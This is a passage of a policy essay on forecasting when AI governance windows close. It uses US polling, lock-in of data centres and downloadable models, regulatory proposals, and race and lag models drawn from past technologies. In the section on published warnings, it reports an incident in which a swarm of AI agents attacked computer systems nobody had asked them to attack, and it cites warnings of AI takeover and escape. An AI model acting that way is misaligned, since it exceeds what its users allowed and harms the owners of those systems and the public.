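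Over the 35 years between the British and Chilean peaks, this compounds to make Chile about 4.2 times as likely as Britain to reach the mark in a given year (e^(0.041 × 35) ≈ 4.2). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 14 times. The data before 1970 also come only once a decade, so the early figures are rough, and Hungary's decline coincided with the collapse of its communist economy. The trend is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

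Leaded petrol followed a similar course in some places. Britain took 17 years to remove it after deciding to, while the countries of sub-Saharan Africa phased it out between 2002 and 2006, according to Our World in Data. Algeria took until 2021, so acting later did not always mean acting faster. Countries that moved quickly could use the evidence, replacement fuel and refinery methods of countries that had acted earlier. Nobody can do this with a technology that is new everywhere.

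## Where AI stands on entrenchment and alarm

Governments have no earlier AI phase-out to copy, but the public became alarmed unusually early. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a mass-market product, in November 2022. Less than a year later, half of Americans were more worried than excited about AI. Older AI systems already selected social media posts and filtered spam, but few people thought of themselves as using AI, so 2022 is the most useful launch date.

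Warnings about language models came before the launch. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an earlier model, because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. Some researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and it released the full model that November. Broader warnings about machines escaping human control are decades older.

### When concern became a majority view

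The longest comparable series of polls comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which shows how Americans feel about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
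| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public alarm about AI dates from 2023, when concern became a majority view. The level of concern has hardly changed since. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate in May 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly favoured licensing powerful models that year and that governments gathered for an AI safety summit.

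The overall share of people who are worried has held steady, but who is worried has changed. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who were mainly concerned fell by nine points, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51% (Pew Research Center, 2025). Adults under 30 were the least worried group in 2023, at 42%, but by 2026 their share had risen to 55%. Jobs are one likely reason, since 73% of adults under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024.

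Because a single question can mislead, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys. All five found more negative views than positive. The gap was widest in Pew's survey, which offers a middle answer, and narrower in one by Quinnipiac University, where 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% the reverse. In a later Quinnipiac poll, from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser concludes that most Americans believe the risk exists. That seems fair, but being "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen is weak evidence of alarm. The 38% who were very concerned are better evidence.

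Many people also want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the research centre AP-NORC, reports a poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, but the share was larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%).

### Differences between countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that again found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, though South Korea is a clear exception.

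Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew found no country in 2025 where more than three in ten adults were mainly excited, though differences in wording must explain part of the contrast. Gallup did find the same link with wealth. People in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

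The 2023 date for public alarm therefore applies to the United States. In some other countries the public may not be alarmed yet, even though people there use the same models.

### Concern that seldom decides votes

Americans generally worry less about AI than about the economy or health care. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll taken shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, in which 85% of respondents considered the economy one of the most important issues for their vote, compared with 69% for health care and 35% for AI.

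The share is far smaller when people must choose among issues. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters named AI as the country's biggest issue, and 4% put it first or second. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) also found 1% in competitive congressional districts. Congressional staff seem to have noticed, as only 6% of the senior aides in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

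Most Americans support regulating AI, even though it is a low priority for voters. In early 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But such answers are easy to give, and in Cincinnati in 1923 three times as many people signed the petition for speed governors as voted for them. Neither party has much to gain from the issue so far, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither to handle AI well.

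### What it would cost to reverse AI

More than a billion people use AI, but the number of users is a weak guide to lock-in. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 49% of Americans used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate (k) of about 0.46 a year if use levels off at 72% of adults, as social media did, or about 0.35 if it levels off at 95%. At those rates, adoption would take nine to thirteen years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, somewhat longer than social media took. It would have passed the halfway point between late 2024 and early 2026. These figures are rough because the curve is fitted to only two surveys.

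A chatbot has weaker network effects than a social network, because it can be just as useful to someone whose friends all use another one. A user can switch in minutes, and the company that runs the model can change it for everybody at once. Chatbots are therefore easy to redesign, but removing them would be harder, since 53% of American voters now use an AI tool at least once a week, according to Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*.

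Businesses depend on AI less than their adoption figures suggest. In *The State of AI in 2025*, McKinsey found that 88% of the organisations it surveyed regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but nearly two-thirds had not begun to expand it across the company. Giving up AI is much harder for a firm that has dismissed its translators or no longer trains junior programmers than for one that only uses AI to draft letters. How hard it is for businesses to stop using AI therefore depends mainly on how many skills and staff they give up, which adoption surveys don't measure.

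Spending commitments are a clearer sign of lock-in. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Adjusted for inflation, this is about ten times what Congress committed to interstate highways in 1956. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, but also includes some unrelated items.

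Data centres are huge and expensive, two of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility. But they can run many kinds of software, so if a government banned a dangerous model, they could run a safer one, whereas a motorway is of little use without cars. The spending has locked in a large supply of computing power more than any particular kind of AI. It has also given investors a strong reason to fight rules that would reduce demand for it.

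New data centres are much easier to stop than existing ones. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 72% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor there, said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

Downloadable models are the hardest part of AI to reverse. A model consists of "weights", the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and some developers let anyone copy them. Amazon did this with Ergo on 1 December 2026. The best downloadable models are Chinese. Once thousands of people have copies, no company or government can recall them all. Governments can still forbid businesses to use or host a model, but criminals are unlikely to obey. The damage a released model can do may shrink as defences improve. Lock-in applies only to models already released, since a developer can still keep its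 next one private.

Lobbying makes AI's entrenchment politically harder to reverse. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state AI rules. But the industry doesn't always win. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how senators tried in June 2025 to make federal broadband money conditional on states not regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan a few weeks later.

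### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have time to correct its mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow work of changing how organisations operate. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around it. Similarly, a survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and other safety-critical organisations to change even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee them.

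They therefore favor policies that help society withstand and recover from harm, rather than attempts to stop powerful models from spreading. They think such attempts would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies, leaving everyone dependent on those companies' security.

Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun to use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also expected AI to speed up AI research. Only a few laboratories would need to adopt AI for that to happen, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would give no protection.

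Later that year, people from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems far more capable and general than those of the time, and that if strong AGI arrived soon, it would not be normal. The remaining dispute is largely about how soon such systems will arrive and whether ordinary obstacles would slow them down.

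Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on most business uses, where a regulator can change the rules for lending or medical advice without changing the underlying model. Their argument is much weaker for research inside laboratories and for downloadable models, which can do harm without any institution adopting them. In both cases, correction after the fact may come too late.

### Rules in force

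China had binding rules within a year of ChatGPT's launch. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any AI service that could influence opinion. These rules are partly about political control, but they also show that a government can make companies seek clearance before launching a product.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

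In the United States, the main rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. That definition would exclude many small harms that add up, like those from leaded gasoline.

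Federal officials spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then released a draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. In July they introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that going from draft to bill took only seven weeks.

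By 4 December Congress had three major proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand:

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | No binding federal safety standards |
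| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

### When companies ask for limits

Some of the companies these laws would restrain now want more regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

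David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios' *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The criticism is plausible, because large companies can afford audits and lawyers more easily than new competitors can. The draft Great American AI Act partly addressed this by covering only developers with revenue above $50 million, though a growing rival could soon pass that threshold.

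DuPont also supported limits that would bind its competitors, and CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. A company's self-interest is a reason to check who a rule would exclude, but it is little evidence of whether the danger is real. The leaders' support makes a rule politically easier to adopt, at least until a particular bill threatens their plans.

### Which parts of AI are locked in

Public alarm came before lock-in for AI as a whole, but the order varies between its parts. Opposition to data centres is a separate alarm, which was clear in polls by 2026.

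| Part of AI | Public alarm (US) | Lock-in | Alarm lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres built or under contract | By 2026 | 2025–2026 | +1 year or less |
| Chat models already released for download | 2023 | On release, 2023–2026 | −3 to 0 years |
| AI services that companies run themselves | 2023 | Not by 2026 | Below −3 years |
| More capable models not yet released | 2023 | Not by 2026 | Below −3 years |

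The lock-in dates for data centres are the least certain, because much of the committed money is unspent and companies could pay to cancel some contracts. For services that companies run themselves, lock-in refers to the difficulty of removing them, because redesigning them is easier.

Public alarm about AI has arguably not arrived yet, since only 1% of voters call it the biggest issue. If the alarm were dated to the end of 2026, it would come after lock-in for every chat model already available to download, but before lock-in for company-run services and unreleased models, where governments can still act by regulating a small number of developers.

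## Can past lags forecast when AI governance windows close?

A governance window is the period in which a government can still adopt a particular rule and have it work as intended. By the end of 2026, AI services that companies run themselves were not yet locked in, so governments still had time to regulate them, though how much time depends on the rule.

### What would close each window

| Rule | Event that closes the window | Can it reopen? |
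|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | A developer trains a model beyond the limit, or too many developers can do so for anyone to police them | Only for later models |
| Testing before release | A dangerous model goes into use untested | Yes, if a company hosts the model; no, if people have downloaded it |
| Control of model weights | Someone publishes or steals the weights | Not for that model |
| Liability | The harm happens before the law exists, or Congress overrides state law | Yes, for future harm |
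| International agreement | A leading country decides it gains more by staying out, or nobody can check compliance | Yes, often after a crisis |

The window for limiting training can close inside a laboratory without outsiders noticing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legal speed limits on AI that builds better AI. He wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. A compulsory wait comes too late for a model once its predecessor has done most of the work on it.

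*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, proposes outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could then block a release, or reverse it if the company hosts the model itself. Stealing the weights would do the same damage as publishing them, though the public might never hear of it.

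Liability is the easiest window to reopen, since a later law can always change who pays for future harm, but Congress could close it early by overriding state law. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June 2026 Congress was negotiating a deal to trade such an override for online safety legislation. In a policy framework, Anthropic asks Congress to preserve common-law claims such as negligence, even if it passes strict federal rules.

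### Fitting a curve to past lags

The simplest forecast treats AI as one more draw from the past cases. Twelve of the fifteen alarms compared earlier have a lag with both an upper and a lower limit. The midpoints of those twelve ranges have an average (m) of +3.3 years and a standard deviation (s) of 15.9 years. If lags follow a bell curve, an 80% prediction interval, which should contain the next case four times out of five, is

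**m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)**

Here n is the number of cases, and t is a multiplier that is larger when n is small. For twelve cases t is 1.36, so the margin is 1.36 × 15.9 × 1.04 ≈ 22.5 years. The interval runs from −19 to +26 years.

The date of lock-in is the date of alarm minus the lag. American alarm about AI dates from 2023, so the forecast is that AI becomes locked in sometime between 1997 and 2042. This isn't much use, because the interval starts 25 years before ChatGPT's launch. Company-run services were not locked in by 2026, which helps a little because it rules out any lag above −3 years. The four remaining cases, out of twelve, put lock-in anywhere from about 2027 to 2052.

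Even these ranges are too narrow, because nine of the twelve alarms concern cars or social media, and alarms about the same technology share a lock-in date. Using only the earliest alarm for each of the four technologies gives a range of −42 to +25 years, while using only the latest gives 0 to +34 years. The choice of alarm therefore changes the forecast from "could be early or late" to "almost certainly late".

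The record is also too small to support an 80% range without assuming a bell curve. With n independent cases, the next lag falls between the shortest and the longest with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), so an 80% range takes nine independent technologies. The record has six, and only four of them have lags with both a lower and an upper limit. Four cases give a probability of 3/5, or 60%.

More cases would narrow the interval, but they still wouldn't show when a particular window closes. The alarm lag is measured from the lock-in of a technology, and each rule for governing that technology has its own window. For example, a government could lose control of one model's weights in 2027 and still write a good liability law in 2035.

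### A race between the rule and the deadline

The second method treats adoption of the rule and closure of the window as competing events. Suppose a government adopts the rule at a constant rate a, and the window closes at a constant rate b. If the mean wait is six years for the rule and three years for closure, then a = 1/6 per year and b = 1/3 per year.

The chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(a + b)t). Multiplying this by a gives the rate at which rules arrive in time at that moment, and adding up over all future moments gives

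**P(rule first) = ∫₀^∞ a·e^(−(a + b)t) dt = a / (a + b)**

With these numbers, the chance that the rule comes before closure is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, because closure is twice as likely as the rule at any moment. The average wait until one of them happens is 1/(a + b) = 2 years.

A rule must also take effect before the window closes. With an 18-month delay, like the one for most of the SAFE AI Act, the chance that the window stays open long enough is e^(−1.5/3) ≈ 0.61. This lowers the chance that a rule takes effect in time from 33% to 20%.

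Six and three years are only illustrations, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the mean wait is between 3 and 12 years for the rule and between 1.5 and 6 years for closure, the chance ranges from 11% to 67%. Nobody has good data for either wait. The race model is still the more useful of the two methods, because it shows what a forecaster needs to find out and can use different numbers for each rule.

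### Why the rates don't stay constant

Elections are the most predictable reason. In September 2026, Everett and Gold (2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut" in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Senator John Kennedy told them that Congress certainly could not pass an AI bill before the midterms and probably could not in the session that follows them. Congress had passed none of the three major proposals by early December, so the first half of his forecast has held up. But Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The rate of adoption was close to zero in the autumn and could jump within weeks, so the window may have been shut only until the new Congress.

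A crisis can raise both the rate of adoption and the rate of closure. Suppose an accident multiplies the rate of adoption by six but also doubles the rate of closure, because frightened governments rush to build their own systems. The chance that the rule is adopted before the window closes rises from 33% to 60%. If the accident instead doubles the rate of adoption and multiplies the rate of closure by six, the chance drops to 14%. If both rates rise by the same factor, the chance stays at 33%, but adoption or closure comes sooner.

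Nuclear weapons show both effects. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major changes in global institutions have needed a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the agency opened only in 1957, after the Soviet Union and Britain had also tested bombs. Chesterman treats the Montreal Protocol as evidence that swift action is sometimes possible, and climate change as a warning that scientific agreement isn't enough.

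Jedlička objects more generally to scenarios of AI's future that extend existing trends, because they tend to leave out backlash, open conflict and one-off events that can reverse a trend. The same objection applies to any forecast that assumes a constant rate, and there is no obvious way to quantify an event that has never happened.

### Do the published warnings give a date?

Officials, campaigners and companies have often warned that the window for governing AI is closing. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* summarises ten scenarios and concludes that the window is "rapidly narrowing". Its evidence is that AI is advancing faster than legislation. The EU needed more than three years to pass the AI Act. Meanwhile, the computing power used to train models was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient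 each year, a combined gain of 12- to 15-fold a year.

This is good evidence that AI changes faster than laws do. It doesn't show when a law would stop working, and the summary gives no date for the window to close. The researchers expect rapid transformation in all their scenarios, whatever abilities AI turns out to have. Their conclusion is therefore robust if the scenarios are good, but no particular course of events would prove it wrong. They also say that countries may cooperate seriously only after a bad incident. If so, the window for an international agreement may not have opened yet.

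In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called on governments to act within eighteen months. When that period ended in April 2026, the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied and California had a law in force, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. The company had also warned in about 2023 that models might pose real cyber or weapons risks within two to three years. The cyber half of that warning was about right, since Mythos, with its hacking abilities, arrived in April 2026. The eighteen-month deadline is harder to judge because Anthropic never said what governments would no longer be able to do once it passed. In June 2026 Amodei thought early federal steps were at least a year behind AI's progress, but he still considered binding rules well worth having.

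The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), signed by more than 300 prominent people, asks governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". With less than four weeks left, no agreement was in sight. But the date is a target, so missing it would show that governments had failed to agree, not that they no longer could. In the month the call was published, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that "the window is closing to shape AI", according to UN News (2025). VandeHei (2026) claims in *Behind the Curtain* that it is not too late. Neither man gives a way to test his claim.

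Recent warnings are more specific about danger than about rules. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September, partly in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he thought that an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warned in November of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Both warnings have dates, but a 2027 without disaster would refute neither, because a swarm might have been capable of the attack without carrying it out, and a "meaningful risk" might be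 5%.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. This is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though his position would matter less if the warnings came with numbers anyone could check.

A testable claim would name an event, a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that by the end of 2027 someone will have published the weights of a model that matches Mythos on a named hacking test. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. This forecast would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers could compare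 forecasters' scores to see whose sense of urgency to trust.

### How far AI resembles the older cases

Speed is the most obvious difference between AI and the earlier cases. Leaded gasoline took at least 14 years to become locked in. Amodei notes that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the leading AI companies' software, though four years earlier it could barely write one sensible line of code. The parts of the process have not sped up equally, so the old lags can't all be divided by the same factor. Alarm about AI came within a year of ChatGPT, compared with 13 to 17 years for social media and mental health, but legislatures seem to work at about the same pace as before. Earlier alarm therefore helps only if somebody has a rule ready to pass.

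AI is also far more general than a fuel additive. Anthropic argues that governments can't regulate chatbots one use at a time, because the same product can summarise a document or help with an attack. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that AI depends on data brokers, cloud companies, search engines and app stores, whose problems Congress never dealt with. CFCs, which also had several uses, are the closest precedent, but officials could measure them as they left a few companies' factories. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a harmless chatbot or a weapon.

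None of the six technologies in the lag table was the object of a serious arms race. Nuclear fission was, and its history suggests that an arms race can close a window much sooner. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that physicists found the first sign of fission in December 1938, and by the following April Germany was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military uses. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing. Some journals held back papers, but Soviet physicists noticed their absence and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. So a window can close in about four months, and restraint by one side can alarm the other.

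The last difference is that harm from AI may be irreversible. Late action on CFCs was costly but still worthwhile, because the ozone layer can recover. If an AI system escaped human control, people might have no chance to correct the mistake. Past cases can't show how likely this is, because nobody would be around to record a technology that had ended civilisation. A forecaster who relies only on past cases will therefore conclude that such disasters don't happen.

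Historians writing in Issues in Science and Technology compare nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph to draw lessons about oversight, but they offer no timetable. American courts resisted the polygraph from the 1920s because scientists didn't generally accept it. No comparable rule covered employers, and by 1983 those outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen workers. The historians see facial recognition spreading in the same way. They conclude that experts can't police themselves, and that oversight must include people outside the field and regular reviews of the rules. They think scientists have never been good at predicting how society will respond to an invention, which is a reason both to review the rules regularly and to distrust precise dates.

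### How long rules last

If a window may close soon, what a government gains by acting early depends on how long rules last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that narrowly passed or failed in American referendums since 1900 (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so a later difference between the two groups should come from passing itself.

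Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by about 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote, so nobody gets round to repealing the policies that passed or reviving those that failed. This fits the earlier cases, in which alarm faded but some of the rules it had produced survived.

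A defeated measure can return. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that towns and cities where a land-conservation measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums on average. Freitas-Groff found that bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, because members can bargain over the details. Missing one chance to pass a federal AI law may therefore matter less than losing a referendum. Executive action can be even less durable. Kornbluh notes that the current administration reversed President Biden's order on AI.

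A law can also stay in force after fast-moving technology has made it ineffective. Amodei would require tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that needs exactly the threshold amount today with a ninth of that computing power in two years, and so avoid the tests. The law would still count as a success in a study of how long laws last, although it no longer covered the danger.

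Bad rules last too. The Centre for Future Generations worries that the AI Act may have locked European institutions into an approach that doesn't suit the technology. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe "regulatory debt", which builds up when governments patch old laws instead of writing new ones. They borrow the idea from programmers, who find that each feature they add to messy code takes more work than the last. The research on persistence therefore supports acting early on rules that are likely to be good for decades, such as a duty to report accidents, but being much more cautious about fixed technical limits unless the law provides for updating them, as the Montreal Protocol did.

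### What a forecaster could track

A forecaster who wants to update the two rates in the race model could watch these signs:

- The number of months between the best private model and a downloadable one of equal ability. A shrinking gap leaves less time to test models and prepare defences.
- How long developers wait before a new model helps to build the next, and how much of the research AI does. Shorter waits and more automation bring the training window closer to closing.
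- The number of developers able to train a leading model. Inspecting five companies is practical, while inspecting five hundred may not be.
- Confirmed thefts of model weights, and whether outside experts regularly test developers' security.
- Clauses in federal bills that would override state law, especially the right to sue.
- Whether the new American hotline with China for AI incidents leads to shared technical standards or inspections.
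- Committee votes, sponsors from both parties and start dates for bills in Congress. These are better signs of an approaching rule than polls, since broad public support for regulation had not moved Congress to act by December 2026.
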